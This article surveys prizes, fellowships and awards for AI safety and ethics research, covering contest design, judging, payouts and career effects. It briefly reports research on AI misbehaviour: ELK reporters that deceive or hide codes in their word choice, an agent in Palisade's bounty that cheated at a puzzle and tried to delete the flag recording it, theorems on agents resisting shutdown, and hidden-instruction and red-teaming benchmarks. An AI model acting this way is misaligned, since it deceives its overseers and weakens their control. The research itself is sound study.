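# Prizes, Fellowships and Awards for Safe and Ethical AI Research: What They Reward and How They Shape Careers

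## What prizes, awards and fellowships are, and who pays for them

Prizes, awards and fellowships are ways of paying or honouring researchers outside ordinary salaries and grants. In research on safe and ethical AI, they range from a few thousand dollars for an essay on a web forum to years of support for a university professor. Foundations, governments, universities, scholarly societies and the companies that build AI offer them. Some funders want a particular problem solved, while others want more people in a field they think is too small and care less about what any one recipient produces.

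Nearly all the programmes take one of four forms. A *contest* is a prize, open to anyone, that a funder announces for work nobody has done yet. Economists usually call this an "inducement prize", as do the US National Academies and the research group Rethink Priorities in its review of the evidence. A *recognition award* honours finished work, with or without money. A *mentored fellowship* pays a newcomer to do research under an experienced researcher for weeks or months. A *multi-year fellowship* supports a doctoral student, postdoctoral researcher or academic. With an ordinary research grant, by comparison, a researcher proposes a project, and a funder judges the proposal and pays before the results are in.

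Programme names are a poor guide to what is on offer, since a "fellowship" can last three months or five years. More useful distinctions are when the money arrives, who bears the loss if the work fails, and who chose the research question.

| Form | When the funder pays | Who bears the risk of failure | Who chooses the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | After the work, and only to winners | The entrants | The funder sets the goal, entrants choose the method |
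| Recognition award | After the work | The researcher, or whoever paid at the time | The researcher, before any award was in sight |
| Mentored fellowship | During the work | Mostly the funder, though the fellow stakes some months | Usually the mentor, sometimes the fellow |
| Multi-year fellowship | During the work | Mostly the funder | The fellow, within a broad theme |
| Research grant | Before or during the work | The funder | The applicant proposes, the funder approves |

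Contests appeal to funders mostly because they reduce financial risk. Challenge Works (2026), which has designed and run over 100 prizes and so has a stake in them, points out that the funder pays the prize only if a team succeeds and need not estimate the cost of the research beforehand. Teams competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize, for a privately built crewed spacecraft, together spent over $100 million. *Rising to the challenge*, a report on the UK government's website, acknowledges that the funder still pays to design and run the contest even if nobody wins.

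A graduate student with an idea about language models usually can't find a sponsor the way a spacecraft team can. In *AI safety prizes*, OscarD (2026) lists this among the drawbacks of prizes, because the people with the ideas may be too poor or too cautious to work for months on the chance of winning. OscarD suggests combining some money up front with a prize at the end.

A plain grant is at the other extreme. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published a recommended grant of $1.95 million to a body that promotes safe and ethical AI. The entry, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026), describes the money as "general support". The recipient decides how to spend it, and the funder does not get it back if the work produces nothing.

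Fellowships resemble grants in their timing, but they differ in who picks the research question. GovAI, a research centre on the governance of AI, lets its seasonal fellows carry out a project "of their choice", according to its *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026). Other programmes assign fellows a mentor with a research agenda. A contest can also be a way to recruit. In 2023, ALTER, a research organisation, offered $50,000 for the best contribution to one named mathematical research agenda and said it might offer the winner a job working on it.

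### Technical and sociotechnical research

These rewards support two broad kinds of work. *Technical safety research* aims to prevent harm by studying the behaviour, training, testing and inner workings of AI systems. A researcher might test whether a model will help someone build a weapon, or look inside it for signs that it is deceiving its user. *Sociotechnical research* studies AI systems together with the people, institutions and laws around them. It might examine whether a hiring tool marks down applicants who write in a minority dialect, and who is accountable if it does.

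AI safety and AI ethics don't logically have to be separate fields. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out a simple definition under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. By that definition, the study of the hiring tool is safety research. They also argue that the definition is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. In practice, "AI safety" and "AI ethics" refer to two communities with different histories.

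Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety research to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that an AI far more capable than people might end humanity. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into engineering problems, such as reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers never intended. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money, treated reducing such risks as a moral priority. Ethics research came out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and its starting question was whose interests a system serves.

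The two communities also publish in different places. Ethics researchers have had two peer-reviewed conferences since 2018, AIES (run by the learned societies AAAI and ACM) and FAccT (run by ACM). Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the two fields in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, taking 1,770 ethics papers from the proceedings of these conferences. For safety, they had to extend an earlier collection with papers from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. They note that the newest safety work often appears first in preprints and forum posts.

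A sociotechnical researcher can build a reputation in the usual academic way, through conference papers, university posts and the occasional award. *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (Smith, 2026), for example, is an interview with the winners of that year's best paper award at AIES. The University of Utah offers fellowships for graduate students, postdocs and faculty, along with seed grants and annual awards, according to the website carrying the One-U Responsible AI Initiative's *Three University of Utah Community Members Recognized for Responsible AI Leadership* (2026). Safety researchers instead built an intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that this freed them from academia's baggage but may also have cut them off from some of its strengths. Newcomers to safety research had no obvious career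 path, which is probably a large part of why forum contests and short fellowships took hold there first.

Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences into AI safety and AI ethics by keyword and mapped who had written with whom. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, which they attribute to separate conferences, funding streams and departments. That figure overstates the divide, because 51% of the authors in the network had both safety and ethics terms in their work by the same keyword test. Co-authorship also linked 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, a real but modest gap from the 21.5% expected if the labels had been assigned at random.

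Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas go further in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* and call the binary false. Still, the dispute is real, and by their account it drew wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in training the most capable systems and critics replied that the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored harms already happening.

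Safety and ethics each include both technical and sociotechnical research. Much of the research on AI governance, which is sociotechnical, is done in the safety community and funded by the same donors. The ethics community around the FAccT conference does technical work, such as developing mathematical measures of fairness.

### A short history of the payers

The first safety prizes were small. In November 2017, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) announced the AI Alignment Prize, which offered $5,000 of the researcher Paul Christiano's money for work posted publicly online and had no organisation behind it. Funders gave much larger sums as grants. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post based on a hand-built table of 323 events, reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy spent $43.2 million on technical safety in 2017, including a single $30 million grant to OpenAI.

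Mentored fellowships grew from 2021 on, and philanthropies paid for most of that growth. The best known is MATS, which has since taken 446 fellows.

Contests got bigger in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave first prizes of $50,000 for essays that challenged its own views about AI. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave at least $18.7 million for AI safety in about half a year, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, and some recipients had to return money.

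In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues treat prize competitions as one of four places where the safety community formed its shared values and ways of arguing. The other three are forums and career advice, forecasting, and research.

Governments became major funders around 2023, when, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, their money overtook philanthropy's. Five public sources in its table (the UK's AI Security Institute and its research agency ARIA, the US National Science Foundation, Canada and Australia) total about $309 million, out of some $764 million in itemised grants since 2005. These sums exclude donors' pledges and yearly totals, and the table covers recent years in more detail, so the growth is likely less steep than it looks. Much of the public money went to institutes and grant schemes, such as the UK-led Alignment Project, rather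 than prizes.

The newest funders are the *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Anthropic's first fellows started in 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship in April 2026, with ethics and privacy among its priority areas. Older kinds of funder are still active. According to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences named 28 AI2050 fellows in 2026, 22 of them early in their careers. Learned societies give paper awards through their conferences, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has a prize, financed by Uzbekistan, for research on the ethics of AI.

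*Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay contest entry, notes that funders still give out the vast majority of philanthropic money up front rather than after the work is done. Much more philanthropic money may soon be available. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* cites an estimate that the pledges of Anthropic's co-founders would be worth $37.8 billion if the company went public at its valuation at the time, nearly ten times what Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given away in total.

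### Additionality, selection effect and steering

Anyone spending such sums will want to know what their money achieved. In an invented case, Mara finishes a doctorate in physics, wins a place on a twelve-week mentored fellowship, and nine months later a frontier lab hires her to do safety research. The programme adds her to its list of successes, but it is not clear that it should.

*Additionality* is the work or career change that would not have happened without the reward. To measure Mara's, we would need to know what she would have done if the programme had turned her down. She might have gone back to physics, in which case the fellowship caused her career change, or the lab might have hired her anyway six months later, in which case the fellowship only brought the change forward by six months.

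The second story is quite plausible, because Mara already wrote good code and had a strong reference, and the selectors liked her for much the same reasons that the lab did later. A difference like this between winners and others, which existed before the reward, is called a *selection effect*. It grows as a programme gets better at picking people, so a fellowship that chose very well could have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing.

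A made-up example shows how the selection effect and additionality combine. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows work in the field a year later, compared with 50 of 100 rejected applicants. If 70 of those fellows would have been working in the field without the fellowship, the selection effect accounts for 20 of the 30-person gap and additionality for the other 10. The programme can count the 80 and, with some effort, the 50, but nobody can observe the 70, which determines how the gap is divided.

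This is why we can learn so little from the usual figures. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, which is a count like the 80 above. It also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research: "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." Hobbhahn is better placed than most to make this claim about additionality, but is also a MATS mentor, and the quotation comes from an appeal for applicants.

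*Steering* happens when a reward changes which topics researchers choose. Suppose Mara had planned to study why image recognition fails on odd pictures. The fellowship placed her in a *stream*, a mentor or group of mentors who have their own subject and choose their own fellows. Her stream worked on monitoring AI agents, and she never went back to images. If the lab would have hired her anyway, the fellowship changed her research a great deal but had almost no effect on her employment. Whether that is good depends on what she gave up, and OscarD warns that a prize can draw people away from work that mattered more.

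The same ideas apply to prizes, but a prize need not have caused the winning work, as OscarD concedes in a footnote. A contest may pay for a paper that the winner had already half written. A recognition award honours work that was done before the judges met, and nobody promised the winner anything for doing it. Any effect of an individual award must therefore come later, through the winner's next job or through people who read about the work and decide to try the topic themselves.

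## Running a contest for research ideas

A contest lets a funder pay for new research without choosing the researcher. The organiser relies on rules where a fellowship programme relies on picking people, and so must set the problem, the criteria for winning, the judges, the prizes and the closing date. Funders have run enough AI safety contests since 2017 to show how those decisions turn out, and several organisers have been frank about what disappointed them.

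### Setting the problem

The AI Alignment Prize hardly specified a problem. Mowshowitz and Slepnev asked for new ideas on how to give a smarter-than-human AI goals that match humanity's. Entries could be technical, philosophical or strategic, and of any length. Work on the dangers of existing AI systems did not qualify.

*AI Alignment Prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) reports that the response surprised the organisers, who received over 40 entries and raised the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000, shared among six winners. Scott Garrabrant took first prize for classifying the ways a measure stops tracking what it stands for once somebody optimises it. Other winners wrote about decision theory, learning algorithms and how to deflect threats against an AI. An open topic brings in varied work, but it also leaves people unsure what to submit. One reader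 told the organisers that the kind of writing they wanted was unclear, and another realised only after the results that a blog post would have counted.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), headed by Paul Christiano, ran a contest on a single narrow question: how to get an AI to answer honestly when it knows the answer. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas about this problem, called "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

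In ARC's example, an AI predicts what a security camera in a diamond vault will show. A thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera so that the video still shows it. The AI may have inferred that the diamond is gone. ARC wanted a method for training a second component, the "reporter", to report whether the diamond is there, based on what the AI has inferred. The reporter could instead learn to report whatever a person watching the video would believe. Trainers can only grade answers they can check, and on those an honest reporter would give the same answers as one that had learned to match the viewer's beliefs.

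The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals on the question in about six weeks. It was pleased with their number and quality, and a few contained tricks or objections its staff had not seen. But most explored approaches the staff had already considered, and ARC admitted that it had underestimated how much different people's ideas would converge. A narrow problem makes entries easy to compare, but it also seems to lead many entrants to the same few approaches.

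Besides seeking new ideas, ARC wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. Its rules described this as a major purpose of the contest and invited "dumb" questions. One ARC employee wrote that a technically trained newcomer who could produce a decent proposal after about 30 hours of reading and thinking would be a pretty good fit for alignment research. A rediscovered idea is nearly as informative about that fit as a new one.

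### Saying what wins

ARC offered prizes for proposals that fell short of a complete solution to ELK. If it had required a complete solution, it might never have paid anyone. It judged proposals through a game in which the entrant describes a training method and a "breaker" then describes a possible situation where the method would produce a dishonest reporter. ARC published nine features that such a situation could have. A proposal won at least $5,000 if it survived all nine, meaning the breaker would need something new to defeat it. Later entries also had to survive any new counterexamples that ARC posted during the contest.

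One family of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers varied more, because an honest reporter changes its answer when the diamond disappears, while a dishonest one gives the same answer if the video looks the same. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that uses the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that fit the video. Its answers vary a great deal but don't depend on whether the diamond is there. Since ARC had already listed this counterexample, the best proposals of this type got an honourable mention and $1,000.

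Another group suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task. A reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words, and proposals that this simple trick defeated also got mentions. Some entrants limited the room for such codes, so ARC had to imagine a far more elaborate one to defeat their proposals. ARC regarded that as a real extra assumption about the world and awarded those entrants prizes.

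The rule let ARC explain most of its decisions by pointing to a specific counterexample, and it published the main types of proposals alongside the objections that defeated them. Judging still involved discretion, and ARC acknowledged many "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, also held in 2022, came closer to a numerical test. Language models usually get better at a task as developers train them with more computing power, but the organisers wanted tasks on which larger models do worse. Under the rules described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), each entrant submitted at least 300 test items, a graph of results for GPT-3 models of different sizes, and an argument that the task mattered. In one winning task, the model is told to end the quotation "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy",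 and larger models were more likely to write "fonder" instead.

To make the numerical test harder to game, the organisers ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which entrants could not have tuned their questions against. They also had contractors answer a sample of the questions, because an entrant could make large models score badly by swapping the right and wrong answers.

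The pool was $250,000: a grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded only third prizes, 11 in all, one more than planned. These came to $55,000, or 22% of the pool. Entries had to show the effect in their measurements to win anything, and many did. The larger prizes also depended on a judgement about importance that measurements could not settle, and no entry made a strong enough case that the effect would cause serious failures in the real world.

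Results from later models suggest this caution was right. When other researchers tried the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, performance recovered at the largest sizes on seven of them, although McKenzie and colleagues note that on three of those seven the larger models still did worse than small ones. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on one simple algebra task but did poorly on the altered quotations. The contest helped researchers discover that such trends can reverse, which is arguably more interesting than any single winning task.

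Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest asked for essays on the probability of human-level AI by 2043, or on the probability of catastrophe if such AI arrived by 2070 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Two thirds of the mark depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the underlying concepts. The foundation published the range of the judges' existing estimates, which was roughly 10% to 45% on the first question and 5% to 50% on the second.

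The 135 entries achieved little by that standard. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners. When a reader asked how the foundation's views had changed, Schukraft replied that the essays had not collectively moved the judges "a ton". This may understate the value of individual essays, since a good argument can sharpen a view without shifting it, but $225,000 is still a lot to spend for so little change in the judges' views.

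Criteria can also conflict. In 2025 Palisade Research ran a five-week bounty for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) lists eight criteria, including "viral potential", a threat that non-experts can grasp, novelty, and misbehaviour that arises without contrived instructions. In the top entry, an agent that was supposed to solve a puzzle by hand wrote a program to do it, then tried to delete the flag when the game's software marked this as cheating. The story is memorable, but entrants could keep adjusting their scenario until an agent misbehaved. Turtayev and colleagues point out that this differs from finding unprompted misbehaviour in ordinary use. The winning cases show that such behaviour can happen but are very weak evidence of how often it does.

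### Choosing judges

A contest's results depend more on its judges when the criteria for winning are loose. The AI Alignment Awards offered prizes for progress on two problems: how to stop a system from learning a goal its trainers didn't intend, and how to build an agent that lets people shut it down. Four researchers judged the entries, including one who had led the first paper on the goal problem and another who had led a founding paper on the shutdown problem.

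One mainstream machine learning researcher counted only one first-author paper at the field's top conferences among all four judges, and guessed that most of their own lab would take the contest as a sign that the alignment community either didn't understand machine learning or looked down on it. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University, broadly agreed. Bowman expected the combination of large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small, inward-looking community to put off established researchers, even if the judging was fair and the entries were good. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which Bowman was helping to run, was open to some of the same criticism, but Bowman thought its partly numerical rubric, larger and more varied panel and additional reviewers helped to address it.

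The organisers replied that established researchers were not their main audience. They had chosen judges from the few people who had thought hard about these two problems. Several machine-learning researchers they consulted beforehand had not found the panel especially strange. The organisers agreed that precise criteria and a diverse panel are better, other things being equal, but said nobody had yet defined the problems clearly enough to write precise criteria.

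That is a fair defence of the judges' competence, but a weaker answer to Bowman's worry about how the contest would look from outside. Outsiders cannot tell expert judgement from shared taste if only insiders can apply the criteria.

Publishing reasons helps a little, because readers can learn what the judges valued even if they disagree with the decisions. The AI Alignment Awards received 118 entries, gave seven of them prizes of between $5,000 and $16,000, and published a judge's comment on each winner. Some of the comments are surprisingly unenthusiastic. John Wentworth wrote that one $11,000 winner's proposal "isn't particularly promising", but that its author had an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. Elliott Thornley won the largest prize for two theorems about why useful agents tend either to resist being shut down or to seek it, and for a proposed remedy.

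The Worldviews Contest results came with less explanation. Open Philanthropy had kept its panel anonymous so that entrants would not write for one person's beliefs, and it did not say which arguments in the winning essays had persuaded anyone. Schukraft conceded that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. One entrant commented under the results that most of the winning essays were about the danger of AI rather than when it would arrive, and wished they had known beforehand that the judges cared more about the danger. Other commenters criticized a first-prize essay that inferred from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. They said an obvious rebuttal already existed. Mowshowitz, who had written one such rebuttal, feared that hardly anyone would know what to do with the results and that the entrants' and judges' effort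 would be wasted.

Conflicts of interest also arise because the field is small. One winning team in the AI Alignment Awards included Ethan Perez, an adviser to the project. The organisers gave the $6,000 to the team's other three members, but this does not rule out the possibility that his role influenced the decision to choose the team.

Judging a large number of entries is a more practical difficulty. Palisade ran every submission itself, had a language model search the logs for real misbehaviour, and then had people analyse all the examples before awarding anything. For an August 2025 contest to find flaws in one of its models, OpenAI recruited judges from its own staff and from other leading laboratories, according to Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition* (2025). Outside judges make particular sense when the sponsor is paying people to find fault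 with its own product.

### Fixing the prizes

Organisers advertise the total prize pool, but an entrant should care about the chance of getting any of it. ELK is a good case to work through because ARC published the numbers. It gave 32 proposals between $5,000 and $20,000, and another 24 got $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The 32 main prizes averaged about $7,800. For an entrant with no idea how good their proposal was, the expected payment was:

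(32 ÷ 197) × $7,812 + (24 ÷ 197) × $1,000 ≈ $1,390

One participant, who was ineligible for money but whose proposals would otherwise have earned $15,000, estimated that the work took 20 to 30 hours. If that was typical, entrants made an average of $46 to $70 an hour, which is decent pay for a student but poor for an experienced engineer. Very few people received close to the average, though, because 141 of the 197 proposals (72%) earned nothing. Each person's odds of winning were probably somewhat better than each proposal's, since some people submitted several and ARC paid roughly for the best one.

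Insiders found the odds of winning hard to judge. Someone who co-wrote ARC's report on the problem estimated needing about 20 hours for an even chance of winning $5,000. Only 16% of proposals won a main prize.

The same arithmetic for the other contests gives very different figures:

| Contest | Entries | Entries paid | Total paid | Average per entry | Share paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
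| AI Alignment Prize, four rounds | about 99 | 17 | $60,000 | $610 | 83% |
| ELK | 197 | 56 | $274,000 | $1,390 | 72% |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | 11 | $55,000 | $560 | 89% |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 12 | about $66,000 | $560 | 90% |
| AI Worldviews Contest | 135 | 6 | $225,000 | $1,670 | 96% |
| SafeBench | nearly 100 | 8 | $250,000 | about $2,500 | about 92% |
| Palisade's bounty | 295 | 9 | $3,750 | $13 | 97% |
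| OpenAI's red-teaming challenge | over 600 | 10 | $500,000 (offered) | about $830 | about 98% |

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The Inverse Scaling Prize organisers reported "over 80 unique submissions" when they announced their final winners, but 99 submissions in their later paper. The difference is probably because people could revise a first-round entry and submit it again. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives a total of $50,000 for the AI Alignment Prize, but the amounts it lists for the four rounds add up to $60,000.

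More money did not reliably bring more entries. Palisade offered $1,000 for the best example, $500 each for three others and $250 each for five more, and received 295 submissions. SafeBench, a contest for new ways of testing AI safety, had a pool more than 60 times as large but received about a third as many. The most likely reason is that SafeBench took more work. Palisade entrants had to package one scenario, whereas many SafeBench entrants submitted a full research paper with data and code. Curiosity and a public cause may be enough to motivate people to do an afternoon's work, but not a year of engineering.

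How an organiser divides the money also matters. ARC spread it over 56 proposals, which suited its wish to encourage newcomers. OpenAI split a $500,000 fund, reported by Infosecurity Magazine at the launch, into ten equal prizes, with no money for lower-placed teams. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries. Teams could have at most five members and submit one entry each, so even if every team had been full, nearly half of the participants would not have been part of an entry. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, ndurner, who received an honourable mention, was glad that so many people had taken part "despite slim odds of winning". Fifteen teams that had won prizes or honourable mentions later presented their work at a closing event.

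Leaving part of a prize pool unspent saves the funder money but disappoints entrants. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered $250,000 and drew 99 entries, so entrants could have expected an average of about $2,500 per entry, but the organisers paid out less than a quarter of the pool. By contrast, Mowshowitz and Slepnev twice increased their prize money after seeing the entries.

### Choosing how long to run

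Generosity did not save the AI Alignment Prize. Across four rounds the number of entries fell by three quarters, while the reward for each entry rose:

| Round | Open | Entries | Winners | Paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nov–Dec 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | Jan–Apr 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | Apr–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | July–Dec 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

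The fourth round drew only ten entries, even though entrants had a 40% chance of winning and more than five months to write. The falling numbers improved the odds, which should have drawn some people back if they were weighing the prize money against their chance of winning. Slepnev attributed the early surge to novelty. Some people who had not entered, or had stopped, said the winners' work looked too polished to compete with, or that they felt they were up against professionals.

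The organisers closed the prize after that round. Slepnev explained that nobody would do good safety research merely for a chance at $5,000, and that prestige was the stronger incentive but would shrink as the number of entrants fell. He also cited the organisers' time and said that running a project that wasn't growing had stopped being fun. One reader objected that the decline should level off, because fewer entrants means better odds for each, and that the organisers could stop if a round produced nothing worth a prize. The fourth round offers some support for the objection, since entries fell only from 12 to 10 and the organisers judged four of them worth a prize.

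Contests that run once must instead choose how long to accept entries. Too short a window favours people who already have work ready to submit, and too long a window lets everyone put off starting. OpenAI allowed 21 days, which is enough to probe a model that anybody can download. SafeBench stayed open for 11 months, from March 2024 to February 2025, and developing a new benchmark, a standard test that researchers run on many models, can easily take that long.

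A contest can also judge entries before the final deadline. The Inverse Scaling Prize ran for four months in two rounds, and first-round entrants received reviewers' comments, results on additional models and early prize decisions before the final deadline. Two of the first-round winners used the second round to improve their datasets. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also judged early ELK proposals separately, and those entrants did noticeably better. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* records $70,000 for 30 proposals, about $2,300 each. If the final totals include that round, the 167 later proposals averaged about $1,200. The early entrants may have been the keenest, but the rules also favoured them, because each new counterexample ARC posted made the contest harder for later entrants.

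### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

Organisers usually try to exclude existing work by setting a date, but this is a weak filter. Mowshowitz and Slepnev accepted anything that its author first published during the contest. Garrabrant's winning classification had sat in a drafts folder for months, about 20% written. Commenting on the results that Mowshowitz and colleagues published, Garrabrant said that it would probably have stayed unfinished without the prize, and that finishing it led to a run of further public writing. Vanessa Kosoy won the third round with an essay setting out a mathematical research programme. Kosoy said that the essay would have come much later, if at all, without the prize, because of a usual reluctance to publish anything without substantial theorems.

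Both accounts are quite specific, but they come from winners describing, after the fact, what they would have done without the prize. In each, the prize seems to have changed what the winner wrote up more than what they were researching. Both winners worked at MIRI, an AI alignment research institute, when they won their first prizes.

Others thought the contest mostly rewarded work already under way. One reader lost interest because the winners seemed to be people who would have done the research anyway. Another could not find a winner with a full-time job in something else. A third-round winner replied that they had been researching molecule design and finishing coursework at the time, and had developed the winning idea in their spare time over several months.

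A defender of the prize granted that paying established researchers for what they were already doing wastes money in the short run, but argued that prizes work by changing what people expect. Somebody who would need six months to become competitive will only make the effort if they trust that the money will still be there afterwards. Funders should therefore commit in advance to keeping the prizes going for a long time, since such people might take more than a year to appear. The argument is coherent, but the contest closed after a little over a year, too soon to test it, and a funder who followed the advice would have to keep paying before finding out whether it was right. Slepnev concluded from the discussion that if the aim is to bring people into the field, beginners need small, steady rewards and mentoring more than one large gamble.

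SafeBench shows that a contest with a cutoff date can still reward work that would probably have been done without the prize. Its rules, set out in the Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes*, excluded benchmarks released before the contest opened but allowed papers published at any time after that. AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents can resist hidden instructions in the data they handle, won $50,000 in April 2025. Invariant Labs, which built it with the university ETH Zurich, explains that by then its developers had released it and presented it at NeurIPS 2024, one of the field's main conferences. Cybench, another first-prize winner, came out of two existing Stanford research centres, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. Most entrants would not win, so it is hard to believe that either project depended on the prize. The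 award may have brought them users or encouraged the teams to keep going, but a recognition award offers the same benefits.

Open Philanthropy's contest, which opened in March 2023, deliberately accepted essays published since the previous September. One reason was to encourage people who had started writing for the cancelled FTX Future Fund competition to share their work. Those writers may have begun their essays because of the cancelled prize and only published them because of Open Philanthropy's.

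The ELK contest was probably the best at producing work that would not otherwise have existed. ARC had only recently published the problem, so few of the 197 proposals could have existed already, and four people who did have earlier ideas received separate payments of $1,000 to $5,000. But the proposals mostly repeated what ARC already knew. Cybench would probably have existed anyway, yet government testers and Anthropic have used it to evaluate the most capable models. An organiser can easily get new effort from newcomers or excellent work from established teams, but getting excellent work that would not otherwise exist is much harder. A simple way to start finding out whether a contest has done so would be to ask all entrants, including the losers, what they would have done without it.

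### Questions that suit a contest

Searching for failures suits a contest well because thousands of people can look in different places at once, they need little more than access to a model, and the organiser can rerun whatever they find. Contributors do not need years of training in one school of thought, which removes much of the dispute about judges. Novelty is difficult to assess because the judges have to know what everyone else has already found. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, notes that OpenAI paid for "novel" vulnerabilities.

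Building benchmarks also suits a contest, provided the contest stays open long enough. The Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, a newsletter that included the SafeBench results, reports that judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how useful progress on it would be and how easily others could run it. The rules also required entrants to separate safety from general ability, so that a benchmark would not just reward more powerful models. Judges can examine all of this in a finished benchmark, without guessing whether a promising idea will work out.

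A contest can grow very large when a computer can do the scoring. OpenAI ran an open machine-learning challenge, not about safety, in which participants trained the best language model they could within strict limits on size and time. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants and says that coding agents shaped the contest. Such agents make entries easier to produce, so a safety contest that relies on people to read every entry may soon be limited by reviewers' time rather than money.

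Few safety problems can be scored automatically. ELK's list of counterexamples was a clever substitute for automatic scoring, and mathematical proof is another. ALTER required a substantial contribution to the mathematical theory of its chosen topics, had one researcher select three finalists, and left the final evaluation to a panel. A panel can check a proof even if its members disagree about whether the research agenda is any good, but far fewer people are able to enter such a contest.

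Broad questions about the future are the least suited to a contest. The Worldviews essays concerned events decades away, so the judges couldn't score them against the truth and could only report whether they felt persuaded. On the day Open Philanthropy announced the winners, it also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, which had not entered the contest. The award, larger than any contestant's, was for a tournament held in 2022, before the contest opened, in which forecasters tried to persuade one another about the risks of extinction. Open Philanthropy called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

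## Choosing finished work to honour

Open Philanthropy's $75,000 for a tournament that had already finished was, in effect, a recognition award. Finished work is easier to judge than contest entries in one respect, because the jury can often see how other researchers have responded to it. But usually nobody has entered, so someone must nominate each candidate, and the rules on who may nominate narrow the choice before the jury reads anything.

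### Honouring people and institutions

The UNESCO–Uzbekistan Beruniy Prize for research on the ethics of AI has unusually detailed rules. According to UNESCO's *Call for nominations* (2025), it goes to three winners every two years, each of whom receives $30,000, a medal and a certificate. Individuals and institutions can win for research, for international scientific cooperation or for putting ethical principles into practice. Candidates cannot nominate themselves. Governments, universities, scientific unions, partner organisations and UNESCO Chairs (academic positions linked to the agency) make the nominations. Nominators must attach at least two statements of support and describe achievements "extending over several years", a requirement that a doctoral student with one brilliant paper would struggle to meet.

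Three unpaid jurors assess the nominations. They try to reach consensus, hold a secret ballot if they can't, and may not vote on a candidate from their own country. They advise UNESCO's Director-General, who makes the final choice. The Director-General also considers the balance between global, regional and local projects and pays "particular attention" to female candidates and to work on gender. Nobody can appeal, and the nominations stay confidential, so outsiders can't tell who else was nominated.

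In the first round, nominations closed on 30 June 2025 and the ceremony took place on 6 November. The jury had to report at least two months before the ceremony, so it had at most ten weeks to assess the nominations. The prize is also expensive to run. Uzbekistan provides $329,344 for each round, of which the winners get $90,000, or 27%. The rest is for administration and publicity.

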